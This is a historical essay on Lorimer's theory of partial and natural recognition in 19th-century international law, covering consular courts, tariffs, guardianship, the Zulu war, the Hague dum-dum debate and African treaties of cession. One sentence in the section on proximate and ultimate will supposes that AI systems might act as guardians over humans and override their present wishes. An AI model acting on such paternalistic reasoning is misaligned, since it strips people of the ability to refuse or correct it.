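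British merchants had reason to fear Chinese criminal courts, which could use torture to obtain confessions. They also remembered the *Lady Hughes*, a British ship whose gunner killed two Chinese boatmen while firing a salute near Canton in 1784. The British surrendered him, and the Chinese authorities had him strangled for what looked like an accident.

Fear of torture was a reason to keep Englishmen out of Chinese criminal courts, but consular jurisdiction also covered commercial disputes, such as those over the price of tea, where that fear did not apply. Consular courts had their own weaknesses. Most consuls were not lawyers, and the smaller powers often appointed local merchants, who might have to judge a business partner or a competitor.

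### Whose regulations a foreigner had to obey

A state also has to regulate things like quarantine, hunting and harbour traffic, and its rules are useless if a large group of residents can ignore them. In July 1879, during a cholera epidemic, the Japanese authorities detained the German steamer *Hesperia* at a quarantine station. Germany's minister did not accept that Japanese regulations bound German ships, and the *Hesperia* went on to Yokohama under the protection of a German warship. Harry Parkes, the British minister, took a similar view. If only a British court could punish a British subject, and that court applied only British law, a Japanese rule bound him only after a British authority had adopted it.

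The same reasoning was still in use in Morocco seventy years later. In its *Counter-Memorial* (1951), a pleading in a dispute with France, the U.S. government argued that Americans were immune from Moroccan law because American consular courts could hear every case with an American defendant. In *Rights of Nationals of the United States of America in Morocco* (1952), the International Court of Justice accepted only a narrow version of this argument. An American consular court did not have to apply a Moroccan law to which the United States had not assented, but the United States had no general veto over Moroccan legislation. The distinction is sensible, but it would not have helped the Japanese much in 1879, because only the consular court could punish the offender.

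The U.S. government also claimed the right to protect certain Moroccans, who then came under its consular courts in much the same way as American citizens. Several powers did this in Morocco and the Ottoman Empire, usually for interpreters, brokers and other local employees. Lorimer had said that under partial recognition, other states accepted a country's law over its own citizens. Consular protection weakened this principle by removing some of those citizens from local law.

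Lorimer saw one attempt to move beyond separate courts, the mixed courts that Egypt opened in 1876. Foreign and Egyptian judges sat together in them to hear civil cases between Egyptians and foreigners, or between foreigners of different nations. He thought the balance between the two sides could be adjusted to suit circumstances, but he still considered the idea an experiment. He did not mention that mixed courts also let foreign governments see local judges at work before deciding whether to trust them, which purely consular courts could not do however long they operated.

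### Tariffs and the most-favoured-nation clause

Full members of the legal order set their own customs duties. When Germany raised its tariff sharply in 1879, its neighbours could complain or retaliate, but they did not deny that it had the power to do so. China had given up that power in its treaties with Britain, which fixed its duties, generally at about five per cent of the value of the goods from 1858. It could not raise them without Britain's agreement. Japan accepted a similar tariff in 1866. Both governments needed money for armies, schools and courts, but had lost control of one of the easiest taxes to collect.

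Every such concession spread through most-favoured-nation clauses, in which a state promises one country any advantage it gives to another. Britain obtained one from China in 1843. When the United States negotiated a treaty with China the next year, with fuller provisions on consular jurisdiction, British subjects could claim the same advantages without further negotiation by Britain.

Japan fared even worse. In 1869 it signed a treaty with Austria-Hungary, which had hardly any trade there, that set out the powers of foreign consular courts in unusually generous detail. Every other power with a most-favoured-nation clause could then claim the same terms. These clauses were one-sided, so Japan could not claim whatever Britain might grant to France.

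European states also used most-favoured-nation clauses with each other, for the legitimate purpose of preventing governments from playing favourites. But the clauses did not protect the state that granted the concessions. When a Chinese negotiator conceded even a minor point to a minor power, the other treaty powers gained it too, and withdrawing it from one of them had little effect while the rest still held it. Japan met this difficulty in 1878, when the United States agreed to restore Japan's control over its tariff on condition that the other treaty powers did the same. Britain refused, and the American concession never took effect.

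An advantage borrowed through such a clause could disappear with the original. In the Moroccan case, the United States relied partly on rights that Britain and Spain had since given up, and the majority of the International Court of Justice rejected this argument. *Dissenting Opinion by Judges Hackworth, Badawi, Levi Carneiro and Sir Benegal Rau* (1952) describes the majority as holding that the United States kept only the consular jurisdiction expressly provided in its own treaty of 1836 and in the Act of Algeciras, a 1906 agreement among the powers about Morocco. A state that wanted its rights back therefore had to persuade the main holders first, and might then recover the borrowed rights more easily.

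### Lord Stowell and lighter duties

Two generations before Lorimer, the English judge Sir William Scott, later Lord Stowell, had drawn a different conclusion from the same difference in legal traditions. Scott presided over Britain's prize court, the High Court of Admiralty, during the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Steigelman argues in *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law* that standard histories overlook how much such courts did to develop international law, since a ruling on one ship affected its owners, their government and the relations between governments.

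The court sat in London but did not claim to apply English law. *Neutrality, Sovereignty and Jurisdiction* (2024), a study of two of its cases, describes the law it applied as the law of nations. According to *A treatise on the law of prize*, Scott held that his court belonged to other states as well as to Britain, and that foreigners were entitled to have their cases decided without principles borrowed from English law. He therefore had to say which law of nations a Moroccan or Ottoman shipowner was supposed to know.

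In *The Hurtige Hane* (1801), merchants from Morocco claimed property that the British had seized for breaking a blockade. Scott accepted that it would be hard to hold them to every rule that European states had worked out among themselves, because the system was intricate and they had little experience of it. On some questions, the rules could be applied to them less strictly. But a blockade was one of the oldest and simplest operations of war, so he did not let them plead ignorance of it. In *The Madonna del Burso* (1802), he similarly said that Ottoman subjects did not follow exactly the same law of nations as Europeans, and that his court was not inclined to apply the European system to them in its full rigour.

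This follows from Scott's view of where the law came from. In 1799 he cited Emer de Vattel, the Swiss author of a celebrated treatise on the law of nations, "as a witness asserting the fact" of what modern Europe did, rather than as a lawyer giving an opinion, in a passage quoted by the political theorist Jennifer Pitts. If the detailed rules were European habits, people who had never shared those habits had a good excuse for not knowing them. The American judge James Kent described the law in similar terms in *Of the Foundation and History of the Law of Nations*. He thought that natural law bound all mankind, but that Christian nations had added their own rules and were united partly by reading the same legal writers.

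Scott's approach had much to recommend it. He asked whether a particular person could fairly have been expected to know a particular rule, which is a narrower question than whether that person's country was civilised, and he did not need to deny that the country was a state. In *The Helena* (1801), a case about a ship that the ruler of Algiers had taken and sold, he treated the Barbary governments as established states with which Britain had regular treaties. Lorimer later dismissed them as bands of robbers.

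This leniency was limited. It was a favour from a British judge to individual traders, and it gave their rulers no say in the rules. It also did not extend to blockade, one of the rules Britain most needed neutrals to obey. Scott had a legal reason for drawing the line there, since blockade is easier to understand than, say, the rules about which goods count as contraband, but the line also suited the Royal Navy.

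By Lorimer's time, accounts of partial recognition had largely dropped these peoples' lighter duties but kept their lower standing. A Japanese customs officer's unfamiliarity with European commercial law did not entitle him to a more lenient reading of the tariff treaty. Unfamiliarity with European law had excused Scott's Moroccan merchants from some obligations, but in countries with treaty ports it became a reason to withhold powers from the government.

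### Why states kept slipping towards protection

Lorimer thought the middle grade was unstable. He did not extend the duty of non-interference to states in this grade, because he believed their treatment of their own citizens often called for interference on grounds of humanity. Each interference left the state a little less independent, so these states were "constantly relapsing into the position of protected States". He considered this worst in Turkey, where Christians and other subject peoples kept appealing to foreign governments against their rulers.

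In 1827 Britain, France and Russia blockaded the coast of what is now Greece to stop the Ottoman war against the Greek revolt. Parry (1938) discusses a writer who regarded this as the first blockade used to apply pressure without a declared war, though others had proposed earlier dates. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the Ottoman government promised to make reforms in its Armenian provinces and report on them to the powers, which would supervise the results. A government that has to report to foreign powers on how it polices its own provinces is already partway to being a protectorate.

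The suffering was often real, and not every intervention was a pretext. Ottoman forces had massacred Greeks in the 1820s and Bulgarians in 1876. But Lorimer's rule depended on a government's grade as well as on how it treated people. He ruled out intervention for the Jews of Russia, but would have considered the same persecution in Turkey grounds for intervention. Partial recognition therefore did not include freedom from intervention, the right that full members valued most.

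The other terms of partial recognition probably made matters worse. Capped tariffs left governments with less money to pay judges and police, and foreign consuls' jurisdiction over wealthier residents weakened those governments' authority over everyone else. When disorder followed, foreign governments could cite it as proof that the state could not manage its affairs. Lorimer blamed Turkey's decline on misrule and its mixture of peoples, and did not consider how far the treaties contributed. Their effect is hard to judge, since Japan grew stronger under similar treaties.

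A ruler who came under protection could keep some legal claims. In 1794, while prosecuting Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, Edmund Burke defended the raja of Benares, whom Hastings had deposed. Pitts describes how Burke used Vattel's rules on a dependent sovereign and his protector to argue that the raja had been entitled, and even obliged, to object to Hastings's demands. For Burke, the law of nations was the law of India as well as of Europe. On that view, a weaker ruler who accepted protection kept the right to claim that his protector had broken the agreement. But he still needed a body to hear his complaint, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings.

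### China's grievance over opium

Lorimer saw this problem in China's case. British merchants had sold Indian opium there for decades despite the emperor's ban. After Chinese officials destroyed more than 20,000 chests in 1839, Britain went to war, and it fought China again from 1856 to 1860. China legalised the trade under the tariff of 1858. In 1883 Lorimer called this China's "standing grievance against us", and asked on what ground of absolute justice anyone could prevent China from raising it with other nations.

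If every state in Europe received China's ambassadors, he saw no reason to deny China a seat at diplomatic gatherings, or a vote if the powers adopted his system of proportional voting. He thought trade alone gave the partially recognised states an incontestable right to some place there. China was the greatest power in Asia and could hardly have been indifferent to the Congress of Berlin in 1878 or the British war in Afghanistan under way in 1879, yet nobody consulted it about either.

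China also had a respectable legal case by Europe's own standards. Pitts records that Chinese statesmen of the period, including Lin Zexu, the commissioner who destroyed the opium, looked for translations of Vattel to support their position against the European empires. Vattel treated China as a participant in the law of nations and had approved of its earlier decision to keep foreigners out altogether. By that reasoning, China could surely also exclude a drug that foreigners were selling.

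It is less clear what a seat would have achieved for China, because no European state was likely to fight Britain over opium. Several also had most-favoured-nation clauses that gave them the trading privileges Britain had won in the opium wars. China's vote might also have been small, since Lorimer did not mean to weigh states by size alone.

A hearing would still have been of some use to China, because British ministers would have disliked defending the opium trade in front of Russia and France. Instead, China could complain only to the British government, whose Indian administration drew a substantial part of its revenue from opium.

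## Natural recognition: forbearance, guardianship and war

China could take its complaints to the British government, but a people in Lorimer's outer zone had no minister in London, and jurists disagreed about whether its chiefs could sign away their own land. Lorimer still thought Britain had duties to such a people. He held that recognition defines the obligations between communities but does not create them, and that these obligations begin as soon as two communities know of each other, however different their ideas of law.

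Lorimer held that a state's duties to another people depended on its power to help them. If two communities were too far apart, "geographically or otherwise", to do each other any good, each had only to leave the other alone, which he called forbearance. Once a civilised state had the power to help, it had to do so, and could then govern the other people as a guardian.

### Forbearance

Lorimer considered forbearance self-evident, but complained that civilised nations often forgot it. Their citizens saw how badly other people lived and wanted to interfere, even when they could do no good and would only waste their own money. He argued that the mere fact that savages "enslave, and murder, and eat each other" gave outsiders neither a right nor a duty to interfere, and that the right came only from the ability to help.

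Victorian governments regularly sent punitive expeditions, which burned a few villages after someone had killed a trader or a missionary, and then went home. Under Lorimer's rule, disgust at local customs could not justify such an expedition, and one that left people worse off was not guardianship, so a government would have had to plead self-defence.

Forbearance gave a people no right to be left alone. Belgium kept its independence even if a neighbour could easily have improved its government, but a people on the upper Niger kept its independence only while nobody could reach and help it. In 1854 the crew of a British steamer took quinine while exploring the Niger, and none of them died of malaria. After that, European governments could plausibly claim to be able to help in places where they previously could not. The people there could therefore pass from forbearance to guardianship even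 though nothing about them had changed.

### Proximate and ultimate will

Lorimer described a people under guardianship as being in "pupilarity", the Scots law term for a young child's legal status. A Scottish tutor managed a pupil's affairs without asking the child's permission. Lorimer thought a civilised nation could similarly "put wholly aside the proximate will" of the people it governed, meaning what they wanted at the time, and act on their ultimate will, meaning what they would want once civilised.

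A guardian cannot ask people what they would want in a condition they have not reached, so Lorimer needed another way of finding out. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A civilised nation became civilised by exercising a will that it regards as rational.
2. A less advanced people must come to have the same will when it reaches the same stage.
3. The civilised nation may therefore assume that, in doing what it wants now, it is doing what the other people ultimately wants.

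The second step is doubtful even for Lorimer's inner zone. He placed Britain and France at the same stage, yet they disagreed about tariffs, religion and who should control Egypt. If civilised nations want different things, a people that becomes civilised might want any of them, or something else. The third step is more doubtful, because a government's present wishes include cheap labour and safe harbours as well as the good of the people it governs, as Lorimer knew when he wrote about opium.

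The argument also leaves the ward with no effective way to object. The guardian can take a people's acceptance of foreign rule as consent, and treat refusal as only their proximate will and as evidence that they still need a guardian. A Scottish child had more protection, because a court could hold the tutor to account and the tutor's powers ended when the child reached a fixed age. Lorimer's guardian decided both what the ward would eventually want and when it was mature enough to say so. Humans under the guardianship of AI systems could face the same argument.

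One way to test a claim about ultimate will is to ask people who have had the education that was supposed to produce it. In 1885, two years after Lorimer's treatise, a group made up largely of English-educated lawyers and journalists founded the Indian National Congress. They asked for elected members on the legislative councils and easier entry for Indians to the civil service, but not for independence. On Lorimer's theory, their views should have been good evidence of what India would ultimately want. But in 1888 the viceroy, Lord Dufferin, dismissed the educated class behind the Congress as a "microscopic minority".

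The most convincing cases for intervention are those in which the victims already ask for it. Captives on their way to a slave market want to be freed now, so a foreign government that stops the slavers is acting on the captives' proximate will against that of their captors. Lorimer missed this distinction because he wrote as though a whole people had a single will. The theory of ultimate will is needed only to justify intervention when the people to be helped object.

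### The price of the Zulu war

The most useful limit Lorimer set on guardianship was that a civilised nation should not interfere if it and others would lose more of "the means of progress" than the people it interfered with would gain. He thought his contemporaries forgot this limit more often than they forgot the duty to help.

His example was the Zulu war of 1879. Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in southern Africa, had sent the Zulu king Cetshwayo an ultimatum whose demands included breaking up the military system around which his kingdom was organised. The government in London had not authorised a war. British troops invaded in January, lost a large part of their force at Isandlwana, and defeated the Zulu army at Ulundi in July.

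Lorimer quoted an estimate that the war had cost £1.5 million in one month, and suspected the true figure was much higher. He said the same money could have endowed Scotland's universities and other learned institutions to the level of those in the most learned countries in Europe. He thought this would have done more for civilisation as a whole and, in the long run, even for the Zulus. In his view, Britain should have defended its colony of Natal and left the Zulus to "enjoy their proximate will for another generation".

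The proviso let Lorimer condemn a war that his own country had just fought, which his theory of ultimate will could never have let him do. But he made his case in financial terms. He did not mention the thousands of Zulus the British killed, although a calculation of what the Zulus stood to gain from the war should have started with those deaths. After its victory, Britain exiled Cetshwayo and divided the kingdom among thirteen chiefs, and a civil war followed.

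A limit based on the guardian's expenses also weakens as conquest becomes cheaper. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with modern rifles, artillery and machine guns destroyed the army of the Mahdist state in Sudan, killing around 10,000 men and losing about fifty. Lorimer's objection to the Zulu war would have had much less force against a war like that.

He had other doubts about conquest. He thought contact with Europeans worked slowly and often left the first generation worse off than its parents, because the old rules had gone and nothing had replaced them. Missionaries, traders and settlers living nearby might do more good than direct rule. He admitted that colonisation often improved people only by "improving those subjected to it off the face of the earth". He wanted the mother country to regulate colonisation so that each people ended up in the position that suited its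 race and stage of progress. He also believed that Scotsmen had a special gift for understanding people in different circumstances, and might have prevented the recent war with the Boers of the Transvaal.

### When the ward could fight back

Lorimer drew up a scheme of the relations between a guardian and its ward, which set limits on the use of force by both.

| What happens | Lorimer's term | Lawful? |
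|---|---|---|
| The guardian governs without needing force | Pupilarity and guardianship | Yes |
| The guardian uses the force it needs | Coercion and obedience | Yes, while the need lasts |
| The guardian uses more force than it needs | Subjugation and slavery | No |
| The ward fights as far as it must to keep its separate existence | War | Yes |
| The ward fights beyond that point | Insubordination | No |

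The fourth row is surprising in a theory that sets aside what the ward wants. Cetshwayo could have relied on it, because his regiments held his kingdom together and an order to disband them threatened its separate existence. Britain did break the kingdom up after winning the war. An invasion of Natal that went beyond what this defence required would have been insubordination.

However, Lorimer also listed war "for the establishment or maintenance of guardianship" as lawful when necessary, so Britain might have had a right to impose its rule while the Zulus had a right to resist it. He offered no way of deciding which side should give way, and in practice the stronger one would win. He even put pressure on the guardian to fight, because he excused a civilised state for staying out of such a war only if it did so involuntarily. A state that could not afford the war could presumably rely on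 the cost proviso.

The line between coercion and slavery was similarly weak, because it depended on how much force was necessary and only the guardian was in a position to judge that. A colonial governor who flogged men for refusing to work on a road could claim that the road was part of the civilising process and that nobody would have built it without force.

The law of nations also did not supply detailed rules for these wars. Lorimer wanted belligerents to spare non-combatants, but he placed relations with unrecognised peoples under the law of nature, outside the law of nations. His outline lists four kinds of wrong that recognised states could do to each other, such as failing to defend their own freedom. The corresponding heading for wrongs between recognised and unrecognised communities contains only a footnote referring back to this exclusion. He had, however, already named subjugation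 and slavery as wrongs.

### Treaties about the conduct of war

From the 1860s, governments began to put some of the rules of war into treaties. The Geneva Convention of 1864 protected wounded soldiers and the people who looked after them. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small explosive projectiles, on the principle that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague produced a longer convention on land warfare, with rules on prisoners, sieges and occupied territory.

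These treaties bound only the states that joined them. This was ordinary treaty law, and it was sensible, since a general would be reluctant to give up a weapon his opponent could still use. The Hague convention applied only to wars between its parties, and it stopped applying if a non-party entered the war on either side.

The treaties had no clause excluding peoples because they were savage, but in practice they largely shut them out. States in Lorimer's middle zone could join, and Turkey, Persia, Japan and Siam had all joined the Geneva Convention by 1899. They also sent delegates to The Hague, as did China. No African government was there, not even Ethiopia, which had defeated an Italian army three years earlier. The governments that made the treaties did not regard a people with only natural recognition as a state, so such a people could not join, and its enemies could then cite its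 non-membership against it.

The Hague convention's preamble left some room for argument, because it said that in cases its rules did not cover, inhabitants and belligerents remained under the protection of principles drawn from the usages of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. Public opinion sometimes had an effect even without a treaty. After newspapers reported on the treatment of wounded Mahdists at Omdurman, the British government came under pressure to follow the same standards everywhere, and it acknowledged that the Geneva Convention had applied there, although the Mahdist state had never been a party.

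Colonial armies usually fought with fewer restraints. *British Colonial Violence in Perak Sierra Leone and the Sudan*, a thesis whose cases include campaigns of the 1890s, describes collective reprisals against civilians, scorched earth and attempts to starve the enemy. According to a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, the historian Kim Wagner found a doctrine that extreme force was the only thing "natives" understood. In the standard handbook, *Small Wars* (1896), the British officer Charles Callwell conceded that burning villages and seizing cattle might shock humanitarians, but thought an army had little choice when the enemy had no capital to capture.

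That last point has some military logic, but it concerns guerrillas rather than savages. A few years later, the British army burned Boer farms in South Africa when the Boers stopped fighting pitched battles.

### Sir John Ardagh and the dum-dum bullet

In 1888 the British army adopted a rifle with a smaller bullet, which was later fully covered in a hard metal jacket. Soldiers on India's north-west frontier complained that the bullet went straight through their attackers without stopping them. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet whose jacket left the tip of the soft core exposed, so it spread on impact and made a much larger wound. The army also used expanding bullets in Sudan.

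At The Hague, the Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed to ban expanding bullets. General Sir John Ardagh, the British military delegate, said that in civilised warfare a soldier hit by a small bullet stops advancing and goes to an ambulance. A savage, he said, keeps coming after two or three wounds and "cuts off your head" before anyone can explain that he is violating the conference's decisions.

The subcommittee voted nineteen to one for a ban. Ardagh tried again in the full committee with a written statement. He insisted that British opinion would never accept a weapon that caused useless suffering, but said soldiers needed a bullet that would stop a determined enemy. He said that in a recent war in India, a man had walked a considerable distance to an English hospital after five of the jacketed bullets had gone through him, and that most of the Mahdists who escaped at Omdurman had wounds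 from the same small bullets.

Neither example supports Ardagh's claim about savages. The man in India had gone to have his wounds dressed, which Ardagh said only a civilised soldier would do, and the men at Omdurman were running away. Both cases suggest that the jacketed bullet often failed to kill or cripple, but not that it failed to stop a charge. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026), a study of the ban, contains some better evidence. It quotes a writer who claimed in 1915 that hill fighters on the frontier had killed several British soldiers after being shot. That was a reason to want a heavier bullet against anyone who charged at close range, whatever his supposed stage of civilisation.

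Ardagh had a stronger case on the medical evidence. Much of the outcry came from experiments at Tübingen, in Germany, where Professor Paul von Bruns had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. The surgeon Sir Alexander Ogston pointed out that these were soft-nosed Mauser bullets, which differed considerably from the dum-dum. He also thought that all modern rifle bullets caused dreadful wounds and that nobody should call any of them humane. The Spectator, a London weekly, took Ardagh's side after the committee vote and complained that all the "non-Anglo-Saxon" delegates had condemned the British bullet.

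Captain William Crozier of the United States proposed a ban that defined the prohibited bullets by the unnecessarily cruel wounds they caused rather than by how they were made. Other delegates found this too vague. The final vote was twenty-two to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

### Why Britain opposed a ban that did not cover its colonial wars

The declaration applied only to wars between states that had joined it, and the fighters Ardagh described belonged to none of them. Britain could have signed it and gone on using dum-dums against Afghan tribesmen without breaking it. So the danger from "savages" does not explain the British vote.

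One explanation is practical. In the *British Medical Journal* in 1898, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker observed that an army which used the bullet only in colonial wars would have to arm its troops differently for each kind of enemy, which they thought absurd. Historians who have read the diplomatic correspondence offer another explanation, that the British government also wanted the bullet for European wars and found it easier to talk about colonial ones.

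The War Office's actions that summer fit either explanation. War with the Boers, who were of European descent, looked increasingly likely. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that on 10 July 1899 the war minister's deputy, George Wyndham, confirmed that the government had sent Mark IV bullets to South Africa. The Irish member John Dillon, who had described them as made to expand, called out "Shame!" and the Speaker rebuked him. Hansard also records that Dillon had asked in June whether Ardagh's paper represented the government's view.

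The war began in October. According to Hansard, Dillon then asked whether British troops were using expanding bullets, and Wyndham replied that they were not and that their bullets had a complete jacket. Britain had not signed the declaration, and the Boer republics had not been at The Hague, so no treaty required this restraint. Chas finds that hardly any British newspaper defended the expanding bullet during the Boer War, though some had defended it before, and that the *Daily Mail* praised the government for returning to the older type. Newspapers seem to have supported a protection for the Boers that Mahdists and Afghans had not received.

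### Objections to the distinction

Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, replied to Ardagh that the distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age, and that "both the savage and the civilized enemy are men" and deserved the same treatment. Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, who was chairing the meeting, said he believed the delegates agreed that no one should distinguish between enemies in battle.

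The delegates rejected Ardagh's distinction in debate, but none of them proposed extending the ban to wars against peoples who could not sign it, so the text they adopted had almost the same effect as his distinction. The ban also required little change from them, since few armies apart from Britain's used the bullets. Raffalovich's principle was less convincing because Russia did not offer to apply it in Central Asia.

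Hamilton and Barker rejected the distinction for the opposite purpose, to defend the bullet. They argued that if the army could use dum-dums on "black" men, it could not be wrong to use them on "white" ones. This was consistent, but it meant treating people equally by exposing everyone to the weapon. They thought the dum-dum more merciful in one respect, since it would stop in the first man it hit, while a jacketed bullet might pass through several.

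Others who disliked the bullet kept the distinction. Friedrich von Esmarch, an eminent German surgeon, appealed to the conference to ban it in European wars, but said its use was "perhaps, excusable" against "fanatical barbarians" who knew nothing of international law and gave no quarter. Chas also cites the American military lawyer George B. Davis, who wrote in 1900 that some peoples neither understood nor observed the laws of war and yielded only to superior force or cunning.

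This applied Lorimer's test of reciprocity to the battlefield, although commanders could have found out whether each particular enemy spared prisoners. In any case, any suffering a bullet causes beyond what it takes to stop a man is useless, whoever he is and whether or not his side takes prisoners.

Britain joined the declaration in August 1907, according to treaty papers published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1907). Its military advisers had recommended signing only if every other power did, because they feared facing an enemy with better bullets. Davis, by then a general and a delegate to the second Hague conference, tried to replace the ban with a general rule against unnecessarily cruel bullets. He asked the officers present not to forget the ordinary soldiers who had to bear the cruelties of battle. The chairman ruled his proposal out of order, and the United States did not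 join the declaration.

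## Land and treaties of peoples not recognised as states

In the 1880s European agents in Africa made treaties with hundreds of rulers who were not heads of state under Lorimer's scheme. Henry Morton Stanley and his assistants did so along the Congo for King Leopold II of Belgium, and British, French and German agents did the same elsewhere. In many of these treaties the rulers ceded territory, often in return for cloth, gin or a small pension.

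Treaties of cession are hard to reconcile with the theory that the peoples who signed them were not states. If a chief had sovereignty to cede, his people were a political community that could also refuse to cede it, or complain when the other side broke the agreement. If he had none, the treaty transferred nothing, and the European government needed another basis for its title. The government could still use the treaty as evidence of its claim against a rival government that wanted the same territory.

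### Cession, conquest and occupation

Lawyers recognised three main ways for a state to acquire territory. One was cession, in which one government transferred territory to another by treaty, as France transferred Grenada to Britain in 1763. The new ruler gained sovereignty, but private owners kept their land. In *Campbell v Hall* (1774), a case about a tax in Grenada, Lord Mansfield held that the old laws also continued until the new ruler changed them.

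Conquest had much the same effect. The conqueror took over the defeated government's powers and public land, and lawyers presumed he left private property with its owners unless he expressly took it.

Occupation applied to land that belonged to no state, which later lawyers called *terra nullius*, or nobody's land. A government could acquire an uninhabited island by occupation without wronging anyone. Problems arose when governments applied the same idea to inhabited country, on the ground that the inhabitants were not a state. English settlers took English law with them to such places, and the new courts might recognise neither the existing inhabitants' laws nor their ownership of land. A people conquered in war could therefore have a better legal claim to its fields than a people whose country was settled peacefully.

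### What the powers agreed at Berlin

Fourteen governments met at Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to settle the rules for trade on the Congo and the Niger, and to avoid disputes over new claims on the African coast. The Ottoman Empire took part, but no African ruler did.

The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* (1885) set two conditions for new claims. Under Article 34, a government that took possession of land on the coast, or assumed a protectorate there, had to notify the other signatories so that they could assert any claims of their own. Article 35 obliged governments to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, freedom of trade. Neither article applied inland or required the inhabitants' consent.

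In Article 6, governments with sovereignty or influence in the free-trade zone around the Congo undertook to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material condition, and to help suppress slavery. They made these promises to each other, and the article had no complaints procedure. Under Article 19, a person wronged by an official of the new river commission could complain to his country's consul, who could take the case further, but a Congolese villager had no consul. Leopold's Congo state accepted the Act and then forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages and killing people. The other powers had grounds to object from the start, but his personal rule lasted until 1908.

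On 31 January 1885 John Kasson of the United States told the Berlin Conference that international law was coming to recognise the right of native tribes "to dispose freely of themselves and of their hereditary territory". He said his government would gladly accept a stricter rule requiring the tribes' voluntary consent to the occupation of their land unless they had provoked the aggression. Clemens Busch, the German official in the chair, replied that this touched on delicate questions. He suggested printing Kasson's views in the minutes, and the delegates discussed them no further.

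Kasson's exception would have caused trouble, since an invader can usually find a provocation. His principle also required little of his own government, which was claiming no land in Africa and had already recognised Leopold's association, whose claims depended on treaties with chiefs. Even so, under his principle a government would have had to explain why the people it meant to rule had agreed to be governed. The United States signed the Act but never ratified it.

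### Westlake on land and sovereignty

John Westlake, who had helped Lorimer correct his proofs and now held Cambridge's chair of international law, argued in 1894 that the conference had been right to put Kasson's proposal aside. His argument, reprinted in *The Collected Papers of John Westlake on Public International Law* (1914), starts from the difference between sovereignty and property. A state that is ceded a province takes over the previous government's fortresses, but if it wants to build another, it has to buy the site or expropriate the owner.

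Westlake then separated the question of who held sovereignty over an "uncivilised" region from the question of how its inhabitants should be treated. Earlier writers on colonies had tended to treat the two as one. In his view, sovereignty concerned only the civilised states competing for it, and the inhabitants had none that international law recognised. He did not think this meant they had no rights, but he left their treatment to the conscience of whichever state won. A well-organised state could pass laws to protect foreigners or animals, he argued, but the society of states had no central power, so its rules for outsiders would either fall out of use or serve as pretexts for greed.

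Westlake also had a practical objection to Kasson's rule. If Britain produced a treaty of cession, Germany might dispute whether the tribe's customs allowed it to give up territory at all and, if so, whether the chief could do it alone or needed the agreement of the elders or the fighting men. Westlake thought a rival could always find a flaw in such a treaty, and that the people whose consent was in question would suffer in the resulting war.

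This danger was real, but it was a reason to set up a body that could investigate, and Westlake advocated international courts in other matters. European governments also argued over obscure boundaries and old dynastic claims without concluding that nobody in Europe could own territory.

He took a middle position on treaties. He argued that people who did not know what European government involved could not grant the right to set one up, since "a stream cannot rise higher than its source". But they could grant whatever they understood. If farmers knew family ownership of land, a European could buy a field from them, and the state that later governed the country ought to respect the buyer's title.

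Westlake thought a new sovereign's duty to respect existing land titles was only moral if the owner was its own subject, but legally binding between states if the owner was a foreigner. Britain would therefore have only a moral duty to respect the title of an African farmer who became its subject. If the farmer had sold his field to a German before Britain became sovereign, the German government could have insisted that Britain respect the buyer's title.

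The United States had reached a different compromise in *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823), which Westlake quotes at length. Chief Justice John Marshall held that discovery gave a European government the sole right, against other Europeans, to acquire land from its Indian inhabitants. The Indians remained the "rightful occupants of the soil" and could go on using it, but they could not sell it to whomever they pleased. This gave them an enforceable right, but with only one permitted buyer they were unlikely to get a good price.

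Westlake tested his view on two treaties made by British agents. In one of them, in 1890, Umtasa, the ruler of Manica, granted the British South Africa Company the right to build docks, harbours, sewers and gasworks in his inland country, run banks and mint coins. Westlake thought that most of this "must have been mere jargon to him", and that Umtasa therefore could not have consented to it.

Westlake preferred an 1889 treaty with the Makololo chiefs, in what is now Malawi. The chiefs promised peace, let British subjects live and own property there under local law, and agreed that a British representative would settle disputes with settlers. They also promised not to cede territory to any other power without British consent. Westlake praised the treaty because the chiefs could understand its terms and it contained no sham cession of sovereignty. It was more honest than Umtasa's treaty, but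 the chiefs gave up the chance to deal with Britain's rivals, while Britain stayed free to take over their country later under rules that Europeans had agreed among themselves.

Protectorates made such takeovers easier. In India the term had meant that a local ruler kept governing, but Westlake explained that in Africa the protecting state had practically all the powers of a sovereign. He thought governments liked the word because their rivals objected to it less and because they could abandon a protectorate with less embarrassment than a possession. The draft of Article 35 also covered protectorates until the British ambassador had them removed.

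### Lobengula's concessions

The Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe, passed through nearly all of these arrangements within six years. Its king, Lobengula, ruled the Ndebele (called "Matabele" in British documents) from Bulawayo. He took tribute from some of the Shona communities to the north and east, whose country the British called Mashonaland. The fullest legal account is the Privy Council's ruling in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), delivered in July 1918. The judges relied heavily on British and company papers, and described the evidence for the African side as "respectable but slender".

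In February 1888 Lobengula signed a treaty of friendship with Britain and agreed not to cede territory to anyone else without British approval. Portugal also claimed part of the region, so the British government told the Portuguese that Lobengula was "an independent king" and the undisputed ruler of both Matabeleland and Mashonaland. Westlake objected that the Ndebele had never been more than raiders in the region, and that Britain had as little reason to rely on this treaty as Portugal had to rely on its cessions from an African "emperor" in 1607 and 1629.

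On 30 October 1888 Lobengula granted Charles Rudd, an associate of Cecil Rhodes, the exclusive right to minerals throughout his kingdom. In return he was to get 1,000 rifles with ammunition, £100 a month, and a steamboat on the Zambezi. The missionary who served as interpreter later wrote that Rudd's party had also promised to bring no more than ten white men to dig and to obey the king's laws, but the written text contained neither promise.

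From early 1889 Lobengula tried to disown the concession. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written reference site, interpreters had translated and explained the text to him several times before he signed. He may still not have understood what he was agreeing to, because a ruler used to spoken agreements had no reason to suppose that only the written part would count.

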